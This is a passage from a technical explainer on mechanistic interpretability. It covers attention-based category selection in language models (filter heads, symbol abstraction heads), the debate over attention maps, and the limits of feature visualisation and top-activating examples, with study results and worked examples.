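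weightᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

where d is the number of entries in q. The head averages the values with these weights, and the result determines what it adds to the residual stream.

One example is the prompt "Options: Bus, Peach, Pen. Find the fruit. Answer:". If d is 4 and the entries of each key measure how strongly an item counts as a fruit, a vehicle, stationery and an animal, a query for fruit at the last position could be (4, 0, 0, 0). A query for vehicles could be (0, 4, 0, 0).

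| Item | Key | Weight, fruit query | Weight, vehicle query | Weight, sum of both queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Peach | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Pen | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With the fruit query, the peach scores 4 × 2/√4 = 4 and the other two items score 0, so the peach's weight is e⁴/(e⁴ + 2), or 0.96.

The product q·kᵢ is a weighted sum like the one inside a unit, with the query in place of the unit's weights. A unit's weights are fixed after training, but a head computes a new query for each prompt, so the same head can select fruit in one prompt and vehicles in another.

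A head also has no fixed threshold for membership. Its weights always add up to one, so each item's share depends on the other items in the list. If the list contained no fruit, the fruit query would give every item a third of the weight.

Values can carry different information from keys. If the value at "Peach" encodes the word itself, the head selects by category but passes on the individual item.

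Categorical attention (the weight effect) and intra-neuronal attention do not involve queries, keys or comparisons between positions, and both could occur in a network with no attention heads. Evidence about heads therefore does not support either proposal.

### The dispute over attention patterns

Attention weights are easy to display as a map of which words a head draws on, and such maps look like explanations. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues examined the weights in BERT and found heads whose patterns matched grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its direct object.

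The same year, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published "Attention is not Explanation". They mainly studied text classifiers that used attention on top of an older kind of network. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in "Attention is not not Explanation" that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that choosing new attention weights separately for each text does not produce a realistic alternative model. When they trained whole models to make similar predictions with different weights, those weights were less useful than the originals in a separate diagnostic test.

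An attention pattern can mislead even if its weights are correct. A head may give a word a high weight but move little information from it because the value is small, or move information that later layers don't use. Patching avoids much of this ambiguity because it changes part of the head's calculation and measures the effect on the answer.

An attention pattern can also lead researchers to misdescribe what a head does. In Balogh (2026), *The Anxiety of Influence*, one head in GPT-2 small looked like a detector of repeated words because it gave an earlier copy of the current word 51 times as much weight as an unrelated earlier word. But in a control with texts of fixed length, it also responded to every new word.

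Three other heads passed this control. One of them seemed to respond to meaning, but it was not a reliable detector of repetition or synonyms. It gave "doctor" some weight when the current word was "physician", and its average response to such synonyms was 29 per cent of its response to exact repeats. But once the text contained 20 different tokens, it also responded to 97 per cent of new tokens.

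Selecting heads by their attention patterns can also miss important ones. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) checked heads in a model that handles images and text against a published ranking based on where heads attend in an image. The top 100 in the ranking included 11 of the 16 heads found at the step where the model reads the next picture panel, but none of the 16 that influence the language of the answer. It included only about as many of the heads that bind information together as would be expected by chance.

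### Filter heads

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, used patching to test whether queries really encode categories. Their main experiments used Llama-70B, an 80-layer language model:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as one that asks for the fruit in a list, and save a head's query at the end of the prompt.
2. Choose a destination prompt that asks for a vehicle in a completely different list, which also contains one fruit.
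3. Run the model on the destination prompt, but replace the head's query with the saved one.
4. Check whether the model now prefers the fruit to every other item in the destination list.

In one head in layer 35, the new query moved most of the attention weight from the vehicle to the fruit. Changing a single head often did not change the answer, partly because other heads can compensate. The researchers therefore trained a mask that switched the query replacement on or off for each head. The training objective rewarded a higher score for the target item and penalised the number of heads used.

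For the task of selecting an object by category, the researchers used the mask to identify 79 heads, under 2 per cent of the total. They call these filter heads. They selected the heads for their effect on the answer, but the heads' combined attention pattern also favoured the matching items. When they instead selected 79 heads by attention pattern alone, those heads changed the answer less reliably.

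The researchers then tried the same 79 heads on other kinds of questions. Each score is the share of about 512 prompts on which the patch made the model choose the target. The model answered all of these prompts correctly without the patch.

| Basis for selection | Success | Average rise in the target's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.86 | 9.0 |
| Person's profession | 0.84 | 7.3 |
| Landmark's country | 0.58 | 7.0 |
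| Person's nationality | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Rhyme | 0.04 | 0.7 |

Replacing the queries of 79 random heads never succeeded. The heads found with questions about objects therefore work almost as well for professions, but not for rhymes. The model answered the rhyme questions correctly, so it must use another mechanism for them. For nationalities, the patch changed the answer only half the time but raised the target's score considerably.

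A saved query might encode the source prompt's answer instead of its category. A query for "plum", for example, could match a peach because the two fruits are similar. To check this, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source lists with no matching item, and the patch still succeeded in 80 per cent of cases. The queries also contained some information about the answer's position in the list, and averaging them over source prompts with the answer in different places raised success by 7 to 10 percentage points.

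The queries also transferred across languages and formats. In a replication with Gemma-27B, success ranged from 0.76 to 0.85 for all pairings of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, including each language with itself. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.83 when the researchers transferred queries within or between single-line and bulleted lists. A query that encoded only the wording of the question would not have transferred so well.

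When the researchers added the saved queries for two categories, Llama-70B chose a member of either one in 65 per cent of cases, which they describe as a logical "either". The small example above behaves the same way, but only because fruit and vehicles do not overlap. If the head added queries for weapons and kitchen tools, a knife would match both and could take most of the attention weight from a gun or a spatula. Each list in the experiment contained only one matching item, so the result does not show how the heads would treat a list with several matches like these.

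### Removing the filter heads

To test whether the model depends on these heads, the researchers let them carry information to the end of the prompt only from the marker at the start of the text. They selected a separate set of heads for each task.

| Task | Heads removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Give the matching item's letter | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
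| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The model clearly depends on the heads for the selection tasks. But its 0.4 per cent accuracy for letters is far below chance, so the ablation probably disrupted more than the choice of category.

Counting and checking for a match rely much less on the heads than selection does. Counting needs a further calculation, and the heads found for selection could not transfer a category to the counting task. For checking whether a match exists, even the heads chosen for that task had little effect in the patching test, so the model probably uses a different method.

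### When the question comes first

Whether the question comes before or after the list can change how the model uses a category. If the prompt begins with "Find the fruit", the model can mark the peach as a match when it processes that item, and the final position only has to find the mark. If the question comes after the list, the items' positions cannot use it, because attention heads draw only on the current position and those before it.

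Llama-70B answered 99.3 per cent of object questions correctly whether or not the question came first. But when the question came first, replacing the filter heads' queries almost never changed the answer. In Gemma-27B, putting the question first reduced the success of this replacement from 0.82 to 0.06.

To test whether the model marks items that match the question, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced each item's residual stream vectors with vectors for the same word from an unrelated text. This kept the meaning of a word such as "peach" but removed any mark that it matched. Accuracy fell to 46 per cent when the question came first, but only to 96 per cent when it came last. This difference makes it unlikely that accuracy fell simply because the replacement damaged the items' meanings.

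A second experiment moved the mark to a wrong answer. If the question asked for a fruit, for example, the researchers could give "Bus" the vectors it has when the question asks for a vehicle, and give each other item vectors from a question it does not match. They also replaced the vectors at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, with those from another question about the same list. When they replaced these final vectors in early layers, the model consistently chose the marked item. The same changes to the items had almost no effect when the question came after the list.

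The mark still worked after the researchers took it from a different question, so it seems to mean "matches the question" rather than "is a fruit". It is a temporary category that exists only for one prompt. The model does not rely completely on the mark, because it still answered almost half the questions without it. Sen Sharma and colleagues think the filter heads continue to operate in parallel.

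### Categories defined by relations

The members of some categories share no meaning. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B on patterns of arbitrary tokens. In the pattern ABA, the last token repeats the first, as in "cat lamp cat". In ABB, it repeats the second, as in "cat lamp lamp". After two examples of a pattern, the model correctly completed a third with new tokens 95 per cent of the time.

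The third token in each example belongs to category A or B because of its relation to the other two. Yang and colleagues propose that heads in early layers, which they call symbol abstraction heads, form this category as follows:

1. The query at the third token and the keys at the earlier tokens encode which tokens they are, so the third token matches its earlier copy.
2. The value at that copy encodes its place in the example instead of its identity.
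3. The head therefore writes "same as the first" or "same as the second" at the third position, whatever the token is.

Heads in the middle layers then predict which category comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the token that belongs to it.

To test the early heads, the researchers compared examples such as "cat lamp cat" and "lamp cat cat". Both end in "cat", but the word plays a different role in each. Replacing the heads' outputs at that final token with those from the other example moved the model's answer towards the other rule. Since the token was the same in both, the patch must have transferred information about its role.

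The attention patterns also matched the proposal. Removing the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to nearly zero. Removing the heads with the weakest effects in the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

The abstraction was incomplete, however. The heads' outputs were similar mainly when tokens had the same role, but were also somewhat similar when the tokens themselves were the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that this influence of token identity could help explain why language models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others.

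The middle-layer heads are mostly the same as a known group of heads that represent a task shown through examples. Their scores on the two measures correlated at 0.82. In the list experiments, only 7 of the 79 filter heads belonged to that group, so predicting a role and selecting by meaning probably use mostly different heads.

### The same categories without attention

Networks can also form categories of this kind by means other than attention heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They averaged the activations for each role at the third token, then subtracted one average and added the other. The flip rate is how often this made the network give the opposite rule's answer.

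Transformers developed symbol abstraction heads and reached a flip rate of 100 per cent with enough varied training data. A plain network with four hidden layers and no attention also reached that flip rate in all five training runs, but it needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

The variety of the training data mattered more than the design of the network. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the transformer's flip rate was 5 per cent when training used two rules and 95 per cent when it used ten. The flip rate also fell from 98 per cent to almost zero as more tokens appeared in only one role during training. Accuracy on similar problems stayed near 100 per cent, so correct answers alone do not show that a network has learned the abstract roles.

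This result does not mean that an MLP layer inside a transformer could replace the heads, because such a layer sees only one position at a time, while the plain network received all the tokens at once and could compare them directly. Li and Webb know that the plain network responds to the same intervention, but not how it represents the roles.

### Units that respond to the surrounding text

Some attention heads spread their weights widely across the text instead of selecting particular words. Their output summarizes the text, and MLP units can then sort this summary into categories. Gibson (2025) studied six such heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*.

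The calculation is difficult to simplify because each weight depends on every other word through the sum in the denominator. But when a head averages over many words and depends little on which words they are, that sum changes little from one text to another. Gibson therefore estimated it from a single sample text and treated it as constant. The six heads' combined contribution to unit j's weighted sum is then approximately

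Σᵢ pᵢ cⱼ(xᵢ)

where pᵢ depends on the distance to position i, and cⱼ(xᵢ) is the amount that token xᵢ adds for that unit. The model's weights and the sample text are enough to calculate cⱼ for every token in the vocabulary.

For unit 704, the largest positive contributions come from tokens such as "UK", "favour", "colour" and "whilst", and the largest negative ones from "mom", "color", "Texas" and "gotten". The unit therefore distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It was inactive on the sample text, so Gibson found its category without seeing a text that activated it. Other units respond to astronomy, religion or computer code.

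Across 1,000 texts, the median correlation between the estimated and actual contributions was 0.95, and the estimate typically left about 14 per cent of the variance unexplained. It was less accurate for texts, such as the Bible, with an unusual proportion of common words like "the". The experiment confirms how the six heads influence the units, but it does not test whether later layers use the resulting categories.

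Gibson fixed the current token as "the" in these tests, so only the surrounding text could change the estimate. The extension of such a unit is partly a set of texts, so a list of core tokens cannot fully describe it.

### Which part forms the category

When filter heads select items by meaning, they mostly use categories that other parts of the model have already prepared. In another test, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted a fruit query and swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78 per cent of cases, so the information about what each item is must reach the head through the keys.

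Success in the patching test also rose, from 0.50 to 0.63, when the prompt first told the model to recall each person's nationality. A similar instruction for landmarks raised it from 0.58 to 0.67. The heads apparently work better when the items' vectors already contain the relevant fact.

MLP layers probably supply much of this information. In the athlete study, five MLP layers were enough to produce the correct sport for most names. But Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test which layers encode "fruit" in the vector for "peach", and some of that information may already be in the word's embedding.

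Attention heads and MLP layers divide the work differently for categories that depend on several words. Symbol abstraction heads form the category themselves by comparing tokens. For Commonwealth English, heads gather the evidence and an MLP unit turns it into a category. An MLP layer can group information already at one position, but a head must first bring in any information from other positions.

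To mark an item as a match, the model has to bring information about the question to the item's position and compare the two. An attention head could make the comparison itself, or it could deliver the question information to an MLP layer that does. Researchers could test this by taking the head outputs at "Peach" from a prompt that asks for a fruit and inserting them into one that asks for a vehicle, while holding the MLP outputs at that position fixed. If the model then chose the peach, the heads alone would be enough to create the mark. If it chose the peach only when the MLP outputs were allowed to change, the MLP layers would be helping to create the mark.

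## What feature visualisation reveals about categories

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, shows what a unit responds to by creating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009. Many accounts of units in image networks rely on it, including Olah and colleagues' work on curve and dog-head detectors.

### Climbing the gradient

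The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a unit. In a convolutional network, this usually means one grid of activations, averaged over all positions.
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Calculate, for each pixel, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the activation. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat.

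Without any restraint, the result is often an unreadable pattern that activates the unit without resembling anything. Researchers therefore look for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for features that natural images rarely have, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They also restrain the image in ways that do not fit neatly into R:

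- **Smoothness.** A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels removes speckle. Blurring the image between steps does much the same.
- **Jitter and rotation.** Shifting and turning the image slightly at each step weakens patterns that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.
- **Waves instead of pixels.** Building the image from waves of different widths reduces fine-grained noise. A method called MACO also fixes the strength of each wave at a typical value for photographs, so that only the waves' alignment can change.
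- **An image generator.** Some methods search only among pictures that a separate trained network can produce.

The last restraint gives the most realistic pictures, but *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) points out that it is unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. Penalties cause a milder form of the same problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that maximising a(x) − λR(x) amounts to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). R therefore acts as an assumption about what images look like, and a soft, blurry picture may reflect the penalty more than the unit.

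### What different units should produce

For a single weighted sum, the best image can be calculated. If the penalty is R = ½|x|², the maximum of w·x + b − ½λ|x|² is at

x = w/λ

The knife unit has weights of 0.8 and 0.7, so a penalty of λ = 0.5 gives an input of (1.6, 1.4), well beyond the real knife at (0.9, 0.8). With a bias of −1.0, the activation rises from 0.28 for the real knife to 1.26 for this input. Halving λ to 0.25 doubles both inputs. The image is an exaggerated member of the category, whereas for a prototype unit a weaker penalty would only bring the image closer to the prototype.

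The formula for x does not contain the bias, so the "both" and "either" versions of the knife unit have the same best image, a strongly weapon-like kitchen tool, even though only the "either" version includes guns and spatulas. Feature visualisation therefore cannot distinguish the two rules in a single weighted sum.

If the alternatives of an "either" unit suppress each other, feature visualisation should produce different images from different starting noise. The dog-head circuit computes ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l), where l and r are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If the starting noise gives l = 0.6 and r = 0.5, each optimisation step raises l and lowers r, and the image becomes a left-facing head. If the values are reversed, it becomes a right-facing head. Without the mutual inhibition, the circuit would compute l + r, and the image would show evidence for both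 heads whatever the starting noise.

The image that feature visualisation produces for a pooling unit depends on how the unit pools. In the strip of four pixels, the three detectors for neighbouring lit pixels each give 1 when their pair is lit. If the unit adds them up, a strip with all four pixels lit scores 3, while a real member of the category, with only two lit, scores 1. Extra copies raise the activation, so the image should fill with variants of one thing. If the unit takes the maximum, one copy is enough. Repetition is only weak evidence of pooling, however, because averaging a unit's activations over all positions rewards extra copies even if the network does no pooling.

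A single optimised image can hide the variety of inputs that activate a unit. The output unit for "grocery store", for example, has to respond to both shopfronts and rows of produce. In 2016, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used this example when they proposed multifaceted feature visualisation. They sorted the photographs that activated a unit into groups and started the optimisation from the average of each group, to avoid an image that mixed scenes. In 2017, Olah and colleagues instead optimised several images at once and added a reward for differences between them. This doesn't require sorting photographs into groups, but a strong enough reward can create differences that don't matter to the unit.

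Görgün and colleagues have since applied grouping to polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated things. For unit 485 in a layer of ResNet-50, they made separate images of burritos and dogs' bodies, and for unit 1524, of submarines, lotion and bulbuls, a type of songbird. Different images do not by themselves show that a unit is polysemantic, because a unit for dogs in general could produce a poodle from one starting point and a greyhound from another.

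### Can people predict a unit's response?

If an image explains a unit, it should help people predict how the unit responds to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method or photographs from a large collection. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

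People did well with synthetic images but better with photographs. With photographs they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than other participants. Choosing units whose images looked especially clear made little difference, so the weaker result for synthetic images did not come from an unlucky choice of units.

The comparison may favour photographs, because the test items were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but people could have succeeded by matching the general look of two photographs without working out what the unit detects.

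A second experiment made such matching less useful. Supporters of feature visualisation argue that it isolates the cause of an activation. For example, an optimised image could show a dog's eye alone, whereas photographs usually show the rest of the face too. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021) made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Fifty online workers took part in each of five conditions, which differed in the reference images.

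| Test | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Second experiment, same display | 72% | 91% | – |
| Second experiment, one reference image | About 65% | 73% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in every row. In the last test, synthetic images raised people's accuracy about seven percentage points above their unaided score, and photographs helped about as much. Mixing the two kinds of image, or blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch, gave similar results. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 per cent accuracy. The squares had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have limited accuracy in every condition,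 but the experiment provides no evidence that synthetic images are better than photographs at isolating causes.

The difference between the two kinds of image also appears in models other than InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test, a choice between two photographs, for 767 units in nine models, with about 30 people judging each unit. People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time with photographs as references, and less often with synthetic images in every model tested with both. Synthetic images helped more in a network trained to resist adversarial changes, but still less than photographs. Larger models and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand.

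The same study also gave participants a slightly harder task for two of the models, using photographs near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. This matters for categories because Oikarinen and Weng found that most of a unit's effect comes from images with ordinary activations.

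Zimmermann and colleagues thought it unlikely that the harder photographs belonged to a different category from the reference images, because the distribution of activations had a single peak and a smooth tail. But two overlapping categories can also produce a single peak, so some units may respond most strongly to one thing and slightly less strongly to another.

### Images that take another route

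An optimised image can activate a unit by a route that photographs never use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first built a network in which this happens on purpose. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a detector E that gives 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. In simplified form, three more units then compute

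B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number. For photographs, E = 1 silences B, so A responds to feathers. During feature visualisation, E = 0 silences C, and the optimisation produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 and could make its units display any pattern they liked, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs barely changed, from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

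Nobody expects ordinary training to produce this exact circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined the unaltered network. They used output units because each one's correct category is known. For every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images, and rescaled it so that photographs of different classes scored 0 and photographs of the same class scored 1. If the network processes an image made for the "cat" unit the way it processes a photograph of a cat, the image should score close to 1 when compared with such photographs.

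The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. The activations for a cat visualisation were about as similar to those for photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas as to those for photographs of cats. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Some of this difference may be harmless. A visualisation can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right parts, and photographs of one class often share backgrounds that an optimised image lacks. Geirhos and colleagues accept the first point for early layers but argue that layers known to respond to object parts should show some similarity. The check covers only output units in one network, but for those units it is good evidence that the images do not show how the network normally reaches its answer.

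Geirhos and colleagues' third argument is a mathematical proof. Suppose feature visualisation perfectly identifies the inputs that activate a unit most and least, and gives both activation values. For any other input, guessing the midpoint of the two values is wrong by at most half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of using the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another with the same extremes whose activations on other inputs differ enough to break the guarantee. Even someone who knows both extremes cannot be sure whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

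Even two weighted sums can reach their maximum and minimum at the same inputs. For example, two units without bias might take the same two inputs, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 1.4 and 0.1 in the first unit and 0.1 and 1.4 in the second. Both units reach their maximum of 1.5 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but a pure weapon at (1, 0) activates the first at 1.4 and the second at 0.1.

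The penalty used earlier would distinguish these two units, because their best images would be proportional to their weights. This works only because each unit is a single weighted sum. In a deep network, the gradient changes from one image to the next, so a unit's best image may not show how it responds to other images. The theorem limits what the images can guarantee, but it does not establish that they are usually misleading for trained units. Participants' scores of 65 to 82 per cent show that the images contain some useful information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form hypotheses about a unit, but not to confirm those hypotheses.

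### Closer to natural images

Recent methods try to make synthetic images that produce activations similar to those of natural images. VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, starts with about 50 real images of a class or, for a unit inside the network, cropped patches that strongly activate it. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of the real images, rather than maximising the target unit. For inner units, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, so that grass behind a bird's beak, for example, has less influence.

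Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to compare VITAL's images with those from older methods. Participants rated how well images matched a class name and how well images for inner units matched real patches that activated those units. They also described some class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. Even its weaker images, at the 5th percentile, led to descriptions with a similarity of nearly 0.5 to the correct class, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

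These ratings measure how recognisable the pictures are more directly than whether they explain the unit. The second part also favours VITAL, because VITAL builds its images from strongly activating patches and participants judged them against such patches. In a follow-up, 42 people did a prediction task modelled on the one with covered photographs. For nine inner units, they chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with an older method. The paper reports no condition with natural examples, so it does not show whether VITAL overcomes the disadvantage that Borowski and colleagues found.

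Zhou and colleagues use an image generator to avoid extremes in another way. If p(x) is the distribution of natural images, they aim to draw images from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x))

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary images, and raising it favours images that activate the unit. Suppose activations across natural images are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting β to 2 then moves the mean to 2 but leaves the standard deviation at 1, so the images still cover a range of activations instead of collapsing to one peak.

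The category a feature appears to represent can depend on which activation levels are examined. For one autoencoder feature in the image model DINOv3, images with lower activations showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. Images with higher activations consistently showed a tennis ball, but in varied surroundings. Someone who saw only the images with the highest activations would call the feature a ball detector and miss its response to court-like scenes.

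Zhou and colleagues also compared 100 random autoencoder features with 100 random units from DINOv3. They generated four images for each and had GPT-5.4 score, from 1 to 4, how clearly the images shared a concept. Features averaged 2.90 and units 2.24. Of the features, 74 per cent passed a threshold of 2.5, compared with 28 per cent of units. This fits the idea that a direction can represent a category more cleanly than a single unit does. The same image generator produced both sets of images, so it is unlikely to explain the difference on its own.

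But a language model was the only judge. The paper's four human raters compared only visualisation methods, and they disagreed widely. One gave MACO's images an average of 1.02 and another 2.77. Clear images can also be inaccurate, and they don't rule out the gaps that absorption causes.

One way to check an interpretation of a unit is to make new images of the supposed category. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, derived short descriptions from the photographs that most activated a unit, then used a text-to-image generator to make images from those descriptions. For one unit in the classifier ResNet-18, the photographs suggested both "curly dense coat" and small round whiskers. The activation rate, which measures how consistently the new images activate the unit, was 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the whiskers. The test can rule out a wrong description, but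 it would not reveal a second category nobody had thought of.

### Top examples in text

Feature visualisation is harder to apply to language models because tokens are discrete and cannot be adjusted gradually, as pixels can. Researchers can optimise an embedding vector instead, but the result will usually lie between the embeddings of real tokens and correspond to no text. They therefore tend to run the model on a large collection of text and read the passages that activate a unit most.

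The passages that most activate a unit are real text, but they depend on the collection searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated units in BERT's final layer. The top sentences from one data set could suggest a clear category, while those from another suggested a different one. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They attribute it to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to common text collections covering only a narrow part of possible English. Some directions in the embedding space match a concept only locally or within one data set.

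A weighted sum can easily produce such an illusion. Suppose a unit gives equal weights of 1 to legal subject matter and to being phrased as a question. Its top sentences would all concern law in a collection of court judgments with almost no questions, but would be the clearest questions in a collection of questions about cooking. Reading more sentences from either collection would only strengthen the wrong impression. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use several data sets.

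Their advice applies to studies that define a category by its top tokens, such as Pichat and colleagues' work with 100 core tokens per unit. Averaging adds another problem, because a token's average activation depends on the collection of text. Suppose "charge" activates a unit at 8 in sentences about crime and at 0 in sentences about batteries. Its average is 6 if three quarters of its uses concern crime, but 2 if only one quarter do. With a cut-off of 5, the same unit's category would include "charge" in the first collection but not in the second.

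The choice of text could also affect the overlap between a unit and its precursors. A collection full of crime reports would raise the average for "charge" in every unit that responds to the criminal sense, which could put the token on both lists of core tokens. Researchers could recalculate the core tokens of both layers from a second, very different collection and check whether the same tokens are still shared.
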